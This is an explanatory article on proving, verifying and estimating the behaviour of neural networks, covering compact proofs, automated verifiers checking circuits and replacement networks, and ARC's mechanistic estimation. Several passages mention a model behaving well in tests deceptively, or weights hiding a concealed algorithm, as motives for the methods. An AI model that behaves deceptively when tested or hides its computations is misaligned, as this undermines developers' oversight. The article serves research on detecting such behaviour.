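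If the vectors are random, their overlaps are likely to be small. Certifying this for a particular set takes a lot of computation, because the straightforward method calculates the overlap of every pair, and a million vectors form about 500 billion pairs. Gross said in 2025 that doing this substantially faster would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless someone had chosen the vectors systematically.

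Filan also asked how much of a proof deals with "annoying error terms" rather than the main explanation, and Gross replied, "Essentially all of it is dealing with annoying error terms." Even in the proofs about combining permutations, most of the computation goes into bounding the difference between the idealized model and the real network. Gross compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A complete account would have to describe the growth processes and also show that no molecule in the body acts like a lethal poison. The methods for bounding errors in the largest-of-four networks carried over to the permutation and modular addition networks, so some of the work is reusable.

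Small unexplained errors complicate the use of proofs to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues argue that difficulties in proving things about networks are really difficulties in understanding them. But they also speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, a bound can be loose even when the explanation has captured all the structure there is to find.

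### Changing the network or checking less of it

One remedy is to fine-tune the network until the useless noise is small enough for a proof. Gross told AXRP in March 2025 that he was advising projects that tried this. Fine-tuning can't remove activity that other circuits need, and any proof would apply only to the retrained network, which might perform worse. Gross thought people might accept such drawbacks where the stakes were extremely high. Without such changes, he did not expect proofs about deployed models, except ones that run the model on nearly every input and merge a few very similar cases.

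The training penalty in *Interactions between crosscoder features* doesn't change the model, but it still makes the crosscoder less accurate. At the setting that raised the reproduction error by only 20%, the crosscoder preserved about half as much of the second layer's contribution to performance as it did without the penalty. A small increase in average error can evidently come with a larger loss of performance.

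For activity that matters elsewhere, Gross proposed derandomization, which replaces a random arrangement with a systematic one whose properties are easy to prove. One example uses quadratic polynomials on a grid of 101 by 101 positions, which gives 10,201 dimensions. Each formula a + bx + cx², with a, b, c and x whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the arithmetic done modulo 101, defines a vector that is 1/√101 at the 101 grid positions on its graph and zero elsewhere. There are 101³ formulas, so this produces more than a million vectors. Because 101 is prime, two different quadratics can agree at no more than two values of x, so no two vectors overlap by more than 2/101, or about 0.02. This proof avoids half a trillion calculations, and its guarantee is better than one would expect from random vectors.

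Rearranging a trained network in this way would be much harder than constructing vectors from scratch, because the network would have to keep working. The proof would again apply only to the changed version. Gross thought proofs would need derandomization but had no results to report. He said he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up.

Filan suggested leaving the network as it is and checking a random part of the remainder. One would calculate some randomly chosen entries of a matrix product, rather than the whole product, and, if all were small, infer that nearly all the others were small too. Because only the choice of entries has to be random, the method doesn't assume that the weights are. It would work even if someone had chosen the weights maliciously, as long as they couldn't predict which entries would be checked.

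Sampling gives up certainty, and it can miss rare exceptions, just as random tests of a network's outputs can. A table for a vocabulary of 50,000 has 2.5 billion entries. If 10,000 random entries are all small, then by the rule of three there could still be about 750,000 large ones, and these might affect exactly the inputs that matter. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to work on it, but had not tried it. He was unsure how to combine the samples when several paths through a network share the same matrices. He also imagined using proofs for the parts of a network with clear structure and sampling or other probabilistic arguments for the rest.

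The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the largest-of-four networks, has moved further from proof and turned to estimating how a network's unexplained parts behave on average. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal".

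## Checking circuits with automated verifiers

All the proofs described so far rest on arguments that researchers wrote by hand. A network verifier is a program that automates much of this work. The user gives it a network, a region of inputs and a property the outputs should have, such as "the correct answer gets the highest score". The verifier tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the region or to find a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. If it does neither in the time allowed, the result is inconclusive.

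Researchers can use a verifier to test a mechanistic explanation, though a verifier doesn't require one. Three studies published in 2026 used similar tools to run such tests.

### Passing ranges through a network

Most verifiers work with ranges of values. For example, suppose a ReLU unit has weights 1 and −2, its first input lies between 2 and 4, and its second lies between 0 and 1. The weighted sum is smallest for the inputs 2 and 1 and largest for 4 and 0, so it lies between 0 and 4, and so does the output. The verifier calculates such a range for every unit in a layer, uses the results as input ranges for the next layer, and continues to the end of the network. Because the true values stay inside these ranges, a single pass covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the starting ranges.

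The ranges are often much too wide because they don't record how values depend on one another. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. But a verifier that keeps only the ranges must allow for the first term being 1 while the second is 0, or the reverse, so it computes a range of −1 to 1 for the difference.

This excess can grow from layer to layer. Suppose one layer turns a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next recovers a and b by taking half the sum and half the difference of those results. If a and b start between −1 and 1, their computed ranges after the two layers run from −2 to 2, although the numbers haven't changed. After ten such pairs of layers, the computed ranges run from −1,024 to 1,024.

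Better verifiers keep some of the dependence between the terms by replacing each ReLU with a straight line plus an error. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x/2 plus an error between 0 and 1/2. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the two x/2 terms cancel, and the computed range shrinks to between −1/2 and 1/2. To complete the proof, the verifier can then split the region at zero. Below zero both terms are 0, and above zero both are x, so the difference is 0 in each half.

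Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks, because each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast for every network.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best tools in the field's 2026 competition combined straight-line bounds with splitting, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

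The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The largest was an image classifier, and some of its 18 problems allowed only one pixel to change. Transformers are harder to verify, so the transformer benchmark used two shallow, narrow image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner gave only one.

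Most of the problems concerned a small region around a known input. A typical local guarantee covers every image in which each pixel differs from a given photograph by at most ε. This includes infinitely many untested images, but they all look much like the photograph, and the guarantee doesn't extend to a new photograph. For an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each valued between 0 and 1, a region with ε = 0.01 fills at most 0.02^784, or about 10^−1332, of the space of possible images.

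A few problems required a guarantee over a whole domain. One set concerned networks meant to certify that a control system is safe, which is useful only if the certificate holds in every state the system can reach. These networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Having few inputs makes checking much easier, because dividing the range of each of six inputs into ten parts gives a million regions to check, while doing the same for 784 pixels gives 10^784.

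### Circuits that agree with a model near a few images

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether circuits that pass an ablation test on sample inputs still agree with the model when the inputs change slightly.

They joined the model and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. A verifier, α,β-CROWN, then tried to prove that

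|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z within ε of the given images. Here f_G(z) is the model's score for the correct class, f_C(z) is the circuit's score for it, and δ is the tolerance. To find a circuit, the researchers started with the whole model and tried to remove its components one by one, making each removal permanent only if the verifier could still prove the limit. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the limit only on the given images themselves.

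The experiments used four small vision networks, one of which steers a taxiing aircraft and has a single output instead of class scores. Each circuit had to work for three images. The table gives average circuit sizes, and its last column leaves out the few cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

| Images | Components in the model | Circuit found by sampling | Certified circuit | Sampled circuits that held over the region |
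|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

Most circuits that matched the model on all three images failed on some input very close to one of them (within ε = 0.001 for traffic signs). The certified circuits matched the model on these nearby inputs by construction and were at most about three components larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

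These circuits ran with zeros in place of the missing components, which does not show how those components affect the model. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran a second test that let the missing components take any values that inputs in the region would produce. Of the circuits found with zeros or average values, 33% to 63% passed, depending on the network.

Adding components to a circuit can also break it. Suppose a model's output includes two terms that always cancel. A circuit with both terms or neither matches the model, but a circuit with only one doesn't. The researchers proved that this can't happen if a circuit has to pass both tests together and the possible values of the missing components meet certain conditions.

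The certified circuits became much less informative as the region grew. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 in the digit network increased the average circuit size from 16 to 29 of the 31 neurons. Some of those neurons may be included only because the verifier could not prove they were safe to remove.

The guarantee covers how closely a circuit agrees with its model on inputs very close to three images. In the digit network the tolerance was 2, so running the certified circuit on a slightly altered version of one of these images predicts the model's score for the correct digit to within 2. This isn't always enough to predict the model's answer, because the tolerance doesn't cover the scores for the other digits. In a further experiment, Hadad and colleagues required the correct digit to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. The certified circuits then had 12 neurons on average,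 and 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

In a compact proof, the explanation reduces the work of proving something about the model. Here the explanation saves no work, because the verifier has to analyze the whole model as well as the circuit. Someone who only wanted to know whether the model's answer could change on inputs near an image could run the verifier on the model alone. The certificate is still useful because it shows on which inputs the circuit can replace the model.

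### Checking a circuit against a program

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) checked circuits against short symbolic programs, which specify an algorithm in a way that a list of neurons doesn't. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double, and another was to match square and curly brackets in the same way. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, looks for an input in a declared domain on which the circuit and the symbolic program produce different closing marks. If no such input exists, the solver proves that they agree on the whole domain. Otherwise it returns a counterexample.

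Somani used this method in three settings. In the simplest, the solver works on an exact encoding of the circuit. A transformer with about 8,000 parameters learned both tasks, each with 128 possible inputs. Somani verified a three-connection circuit for quotation marks and a six-connection circuit for brackets. Somani acknowledges that brute force could have checked the 128 answers for each task. But the solver also proved that the choice would stay the same if every number in the circuit's final internal state changed by up to 0.01. Brute force can't prove this because there are infinitely many such changes.

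Some circuits are too hard to encode exactly, so Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate each one and checked the program against this stand-in. The program for quotation marks had matched every example in the data used to develop it, but the solver found that it was wrong on an exclamation mark followed by a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program output a double mark, while the circuit and the stand-in both output a single one. The program for brackets passed the check. Such a proof is about the stand-in and applies to the circuit only on inputs where someone has checked that the two agree.

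In the remaining setting, the model is changed so that it runs the program. Somani took a model the size of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model), then simplified its attention and removed its normalization steps to make proofs easier. Somani first tried to find exact circuits in this model by pruning it. A quotation circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. A bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

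Somani then replaced two attention heads with programs that choose which positions to read by fixed rules. Somani froze all the other weights and further trained only how the model uses what the programs read. One program turned out to be unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections. Somani verified in 67 seconds that this circuit chooses the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a declared list. The choice also stays the same under any change of up to 0.015 in each number of the final internal state.

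This guarantee is about a circuit in a modified model and covers only the 1,280 prompts on the list. Somani had also run the model on all of them, so the proof adds little for someone who wants to predict its answers. Somani reports a counterexample from outside the list. The result does show that the installed program is enough to produce the right answers on the list.

It does not show that the full model relies on the program. With both program heads switched off, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because the original network already had another way to do the task. Somani froze the other weights partly to keep further training from creating more alternatives.

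### Replacement networks for language models

Researchers who study larger language models often train a sparser replacement network that imitates part of the model and has units, called features, that are easier to interpret than the model's own. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's internal activity at one layer using a small number of active features. A transcoder imitates the output of an MLP, the part of each transformer layer that consists of ReLU-like units. Much of the work on tracing circuits in large models relies on such replacements, so its conclusions depend on how closely they match the original.

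Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested replacement networks for five models with between 124 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles, picked a word in each that has several meanings, and paraphrased the text before it. For minor paraphrases, they replaced one word with a synonym, and for major ones, they had a language model rephrase the sentence. They recorded the model's activity at the chosen word for each version. The lowest and highest recorded values of each number in a layer defined a box that contained the activity for all the versions.

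They searched each box for the point that most changed the 20 strongest features. They measured overlap as the number of features on both the old and new lists, divided by the number on at least one of them. For minor paraphrases, the average overlap across layers ranged from 0.37 for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder to 0.79 for its transcoder. For major paraphrases, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54 across all the replacement networks. An overlap of 0.13 means about 5 of the 20 features remain.

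These figures don't measure how much the features change under an actual paraphrase. A box contains many combinations of values that no recorded sentence produced, and its worst point may not correspond to any sentence. The search may also have missed worse points, so the true minimum over the box could be lower.

### The certified gap

The search can only show that the largest mismatch is at least a certain size. To find an upper limit, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier that passes ranges of values through the replacement network and the part of the model it imitates. The verifier looks for a number δ such that, everywhere in the box, each value in the replacement's output is within δ of the model's. A smaller δ means a more faithful replacement.

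In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified gap for the sparse autoencoder was typically below 1, which is about how much paraphrasing changed the model's own activity. The gap grew in later layers, where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the replacement still allows meaningful interpretation. Loose ranges can't fully explain the growth, because the search also found larger actual mismatches in those layers. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a calculation rather than reproduce their input.

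In another experiment, the guarantee weakened quickly as the region grew. For the layer 6 sparse autoencoder, Ladner and Althoff used boxes that extended the same distance in every direction. The median certified gap was 11 at a distance of 0.01 and 320 at 0.1. At 0.5, with a box five times as wide, it was 160 times larger, at 51,200.

They then retrained this autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the region its errors could fill. This reduced the certified gap for the paraphrase boxes by about 90%, to a median of about 50. The gap was still about 70 times as large as the variation it covered, since the boxes typically extended no more than 0.7 from their centers. For a quarter of the sentences, it was still above 870. But for uniform boxes extending only 0.01, retraining almost tripled the certified gap, from 11 to 30.

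The same ranges show which features must remain among the 20 strongest. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. After retraining, only 2 or 3 of the original 20 features passed this test. The others might also stay, but the verifier couldn't prove it.

Ladner and Althoff think the features are unstable partly because of GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changes on 21% of minor paraphrases. A faithful replacement's features should change when the model's own computation changes, so unstable features alone don't show that a replacement is unfaithful. But an auditor who reads the features for one wording can't assume they will be the same for another.

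The method also works on larger replacement networks, though with looser limits. The replacement network for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with 1.2 billion parameters, has 131,072 features in each layer. For major paraphrases at layer 1, the verifier typically couldn't classify 131,037 of them as active or inactive. It could still certify a median gap of 1.9 by using the fact that at most 32 features can be active at a time.

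Each of these guarantees covers the replacement for one part of a model, within a box around the activity that one sentence produces. Someone with a new paraphrase of that sentence can run the model up to that part and check whether the activity falls inside the box. If it does, the replacement reproduces every value to within δ. This isn't enough to predict the model's next word, which also depends on all the later layers.

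To cover the whole model, the verifier would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls inside the next layer's box. Ladner and Althoff propose this as a goal but have not achieved it. They report that their boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. They could enlarge the boxes, but the certified gap grows much faster than the boxes do. They also suggest using more computation to get tighter ranges, or retraining the language model so that its outputs vary less.

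## Estimating behavior from the weights without a proof

ARC's researchers deduce a network's behavior from its weights without the guarantees of proofs and verifiers. They estimate its average output, presuming that quantities are independent unless they know of a connection. Under this presumption, small errors mostly cancel instead of adding up as in a worst-case bound. ARC has called this reasoning a heuristic argument and now calls the resulting number a mechanistic estimate. The true average can lie above or below the estimate, so the estimate isn't a bound.

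The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is mainly interested in catastrophes too rare to turn up in tests. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simplified example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who understands the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent can multiply the three chances to get a 10^−18 chance of catastrophe. Seeing a catastrophe in random tests would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three chances separately.

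### A rule against extrapolating from samples

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explains the word "mechanistic" by the rule that an estimator must never assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior.

Suppose a network takes n bits as input, so there are 2^n possible inputs. A rough argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output but no other information about its structure. The network then outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling estimates the average as 1 because it treats those inputs as representative. A mechanistic estimator can use the 100 results only for the inputs they came from. It keeps the original guess of 0 for all the others, so it estimates the average as 100/2^n, which is about 0.0001 for 20 bits.

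If the network returns 1 on every input, this estimate is about as wrong as it could be. ARC's researchers believe that a short explanation would then exist, and that the estimator could return 1 given that explanation.

The rule also applies inside the network. If two units rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the estimator can't assume that they do so on others. It also excludes Filan's proposal to check only random entries of a matrix product. An estimator may choose at random which parts to examine, as long as it draws no conclusions about the parts it leaves out. ARC is this strict because a model's good behavior in tests might be deceptive. ARC therefore wants estimates that don't rely on good behavior in any sample, even a sample of the model's internal activity.

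The explanations ARC has in mind are meant to give an algorithm what it needs to calculate an estimate. People don't need to understand them, so they could be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

### The matching sampling principle

If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well with about the same amount of computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle. More exactly, every architecture has an estimator G such that, for any weights θ, some short explanation π makes this inequality true:

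E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

Here M_θ is the network with weights θ. Its input has two parts, c and x, which are both random bit strings. The number to estimate is E_x[M_θ(c, x)], the average output over all x for a fixed c. Var_x is the variance of the output over x, and E_c is an average over c. The explanation can be larger than the weights by at most a constant factor. The tolerance ε determines G's time limit, which is about the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.

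The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the average squared error of sampling 1/ε² inputs. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has time for about 10,000 runs, and its average squared error can be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance.

Without the extra input c, the explanation could just be the correct average, and G could copy it. Because c varies, the explanation has to help with many different questions about the network.

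ARC's argument for the principle starts from a circuit of logic gates with 100 input bits. Suppose a simple calculation puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, and the difference is too large to be a coincidence. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, but a mechanistic estimator would need an explanation for it. One possible explanation is that several gates use the same inputs. For the circuit "(A and B) and (B and C)", a calculation that treats the two halves as independent gives 1/16, but the answer is 1/8 because B appears in both. Another possible explanation is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, the explanation only has to identify those ten bits, because the estimator can check the combinations itself.

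A stronger version of the conjecture is false. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) proposed in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that mechanistic estimators can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. They found estimators that do so for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim and proved it correct. The original conjecture requires only that mechanistic estimators match sampling, so the counterexample doesn't refute it.

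### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC's most developed method is cumulant propagation, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu introduced in 2022. It carries an approximate probability distribution over values through the network, whereas a verifier carries ranges of values.

The description consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the units' average values. The second-order cumulants are the variances, which measure how much each value varies, and the covariances, which measure how much pairs of values vary together. Higher-order cumulants involve three or more values at a time, which may include repeats. They are all zero for a normal distribution (a bell curve), so they measure how far the distribution departs from normal.

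Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply the method to networks in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so every other cumulant is zero.
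2. Work out the cumulants of the weighted sums in the next layer. An exact formula gives these from the weights and the previous cumulants.
3. Estimate how the ReLU function changes the cumulants. This step is approximate. The algorithm replaces ReLU with a polynomial that fits it well where the sums are likely to lie, and drops the smaller terms.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for each layer, and read off the average output at the end.

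A small example shows how assuming a normal distribution causes the error. Suppose one ReLU unit has weights 3 and 4 on two independent standard normal inputs, and another has weights 4 and −3. Both weighted sums are normal with a standard deviation of 5, and they are independent because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. After ReLU, each unit has an average output of about 1.99 and a variance of about 8.5. A ReLU unit in the next layer takes the first output minus the second. This difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 17. If it were normal, the new unit's average output would be 1.65, but the true average is 1.41.

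The difference isn't normally distributed, because it is exactly zero for the quarter of inputs that turn off both units in the first layer. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 1.56. In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up contributions from hundreds of others, so its sum is usually much closer to normal and the errors are smaller.

The covariance between two different units usually shrinks as the network gets wider, so the algorithm can safely ignore its higher powers. But a unit's own variance doesn't shrink, so ignoring its higher powers causes an error that doesn't shrink either. Wu and colleagues therefore treat cumulants with repeated units separately. Without this and one other correction, the squared error wouldn't fall as the network gets wider, but with them it falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width and K is the highest order of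 cumulant that the algorithm tracks in full.

### Faster than sampling in wide random networks

One run of a network with n units in each layer takes about n² operations per layer. Sampling therefore needs about n²/ε² operations to reduce the squared error to ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε², which makes it faster by a factor of n. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, random weights, and sufficiently small ε. It also assumes a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU, although they expect that the proof can be extended.

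The theorem doesn't specify how wide a network has to be, so experiments also tested ReLU networks of up to 256 units per layer. The average output over about 17 billion random inputs served as the reference value for each network. With four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

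These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling does, because the researchers didn't try to make the code fast.

The gains were larger for rare outputs. In one test, the researchers replaced the last ReLU layer with a rule that outputs 1 when a unit's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a probability. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. By the rule of three, seeing no events in that many samples would rule out only probabilities above about 1 in 1,900. The algorithm's typical error was below 30% of the true value for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. It did better than sampling and three other methods for probabilities down to nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

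Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied the same problem in language models in 2025, using both mechanistic and other methods. One group of their methods, activation extrapolation, shares features with the new approach. The aim in both works is to estimate the probability of a dangerous output that never appears in a sample. Developers could then train a model to lower that estimate, even if the model had never produced the output.

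The evidence for random networks is strong, but it concerns the average error over many random draws of the weights. The method may still do badly on an individual network, and unlike a compact proof, it doesn't give an error limit for that network.

### Depth and training

Errors build up with depth here too. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd held a contest to find better methods for random networks. Entrants had to estimate the average output of each final unit within a fixed number of operations, and could use any method, including sampling. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that its own methods "break down as the depth grows" but that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

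The first phase didn't support this. Its networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organizers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. The entrant jamesrahenry, who placed 133rd of 311 on the first phase's public leaderboard, found in tests that formulas beat sampling up to about 24 layers at width 64 and past 48 layers at width 1,024. At width 256 and 32 layers, the first phase's size, the two were almost even.

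A leaderboard shows what entrants achieved in a few weeks, so it can't show what the best possible algorithm looks like. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also offered separate prizes for ideas, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favor mechanistic methods over heavy sampling and finely tuned constants. Still, ARC had expected random networks to be the easy case.

The behavior of a trained network is harder to estimate than that of a wide random network, where the low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. Training can make a particular combination of units important, and that combination's effect may show up only in a higher-order cumulant. An algorithm can't track all the higher-order cumulants, because even a layer of 256 units has about 175 million combinations of four different units and 370 billion combinations of six.

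*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the problem to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the result for random networks is part of the base case. The inductive step would update the estimator's explanation after each training step, so that the explanation always identified which higher-order cumulants to track. ARC doesn't yet have a method for this.

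Wu and colleagues used mechanistic estimates to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable once the weights were no longer random.

### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to derive the accuracy of very small trained networks by hand. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time, updating their hidden ReLU units after each, and then compute a logit for every position.

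The smallest network has ten parameters and two hidden units. It reads two numbers, so the second largest is the smaller one. ARC found weights that identify it perfectly. After the network reads x₀ and x₁, the hidden units contain ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). If the numbers are 3 and 1, the units contain 0 and 2, which means the second number is smaller.

The trained network's weights follow the same pattern of signs but are slightly off. ARC showed that the possible pairs of numbers fall into six regions, and that in each region the difference between the two logits is

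a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the region. The network is right when this has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. In four of the regions, that is always the case. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal only to within about one part in 2,048. On a graph of x₀ against x₁, the line where the network changes its answer is therefore slightly tilted from the line x₀ = x₁, and the network is wrong on inputs between the two lines.

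The inputs are independent and normally distributed, so every direction on the graph is equally likely. A relative difference of 1/2,048 tilts the line by half as much, or 1/4,096 of a radian. The tilt creates a narrow wedge of errors on each side of the center, and the two wedges together span 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This derivation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

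ARC uses a method called surprise accounting to judge whether such an explanation is complete. A result that had a 1 in 2^k chance of occurring counts as k bits of surprise. The total is the surprise of the facts used in the explanation plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting its weights.

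For the ten-parameter network, the explanation takes 14 bits to give the signs of all ten weights and the answers to four yes-or-no questions about their sizes. Comparing a₀ with a₁ takes another 4 bits in total for four regions, and 11 bits for each of the other two regions, where the two match to one part in 2^11. The total is about 40 bits. The calculation gives nearly the exact accuracy, so almost nothing remains to be explained. ARC thinks that training plausibly needed about 40 bits of optimization to find these weights, so it counts the network as understood. The comparison is informal, because nobody has measured the optimization independently.

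Checking regions one by one doesn't scale, because their number can grow exponentially with sequence length. The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC says it "more-or-less" understands the network.

This approach has failed on a network with 432 parameters that takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what some of its 16 hidden units do. One stores the largest number up to the previous step, and another computes how much the newest number raises that maximum. Others approximate the largest number with one position left out, minus the newest number. ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but it has 22 hidden units, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained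 network's units to the hand-built ones. Eleven of the trained units remain largely unexplained, and ARC hasn't worked out how much the approximations for the other five affect the accuracy.

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. Readers soon made some progress. One found that a simple formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the activity of four hidden units (an R² of 0.992), although the figure was closer to 95% for some subsets. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared.

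The fit is close, but it doesn't give an estimate of accuracy. The unexplained 0.8% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about 9% of the standard deviation, which could easily change the answer when two numbers are nearly equal. The formula also doesn't show how the other hidden units affect the logits. The reader found the fit by observing the units as the network ran and can only partly explain how the weights produce it, so under ARC's rule, an estimator can't assume that the fit holds on other inputs.

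Another reader described how the network computes whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. The hidden units contain a main signal for position and a correction, about a quarter as large, that depends on the order. Turning this into an estimate would again require deducing the relationships from the weights and then calculating how often the two signals together give the right answer.

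Language models have billions of parameters, far more than the 432 in this network. ARC argues that its failure on the smaller network should worry anyone who hopes to understand language models completely, since those models can easily do the same task. But ARC doesn't expect people to analyze large networks by hand this way, and sees the work mainly as a warm-up for algorithms that would find the structure automatically.

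### Assumptions, definitions and real data

The clearest weakness of a mechanistic estimate is that its assumptions may be false. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of estimating how many of the whole numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. A mechanistic estimate might rest on the assumptions that about half do and that the result for one number is no evidence about any other. Checking a million numbers would then hardly change the estimate, because they make up only about a thousandth of the total. If the true share were 90%, a million random samples would make this obvious, but the mechanistic estimate would stay close to 50%.

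ARC accepts that such assumptions can fail, but replies that a large failure always has a reason, which someone could add to the explanation to correct the estimate. ARC's researchers call this the no-coincidence principle. It is a reasonable working assumption in mathematics, but it offers little protection to someone who doesn't yet know the reason. With a poor explanation, a compact proof gives a low bound, which is at least a warning, while a mechanistic estimator can give a precise but wrong number. Researchers can compare estimates with samples when the behavior is common, but not for the very rare failures that interest ARC most.

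The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" also matters because the matching sampling principle is trivially true if sampling counts as mechanistic. ARC suggests checking whether a method avoids random sampling, but admits that this test isn't entirely correct. Its researchers say they agree well enough about particular methods for the principle to guide their work. The theorem about wide random networks doesn't depend on this agreement, because it is about a specific algorithm.

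Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people will ask a chatbot about homework or relationships, so researchers have to estimate the input distribution from data. This seems to bring back the assumption that unseen cases resemble seen ones, but ARC argues that the assumption is riskier for the model than for its inputs. Training has optimized the model to look good to its developers, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has optimized the world's data in this way. On this view, researchers can learn about the inputs from samples as long as they analyze the model mechanistically.

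For example, suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. Researchers could estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output for that distribution. This can be more accurate than averaging the model's outputs on the same samples, because it uses them only to estimate one number. A chatbot's inputs are much more complicated, and ARC has spent little time on this part of the problem. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, which makes the distinction between model and data less clear. And if the samples contain no snow, the estimated distribution may leave it out too.

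### Recording structure during training

Someone could in principle hide an algorithm in a network's weights so well that no practical analysis would reveal it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears, rather than rely on the finished weights alone.

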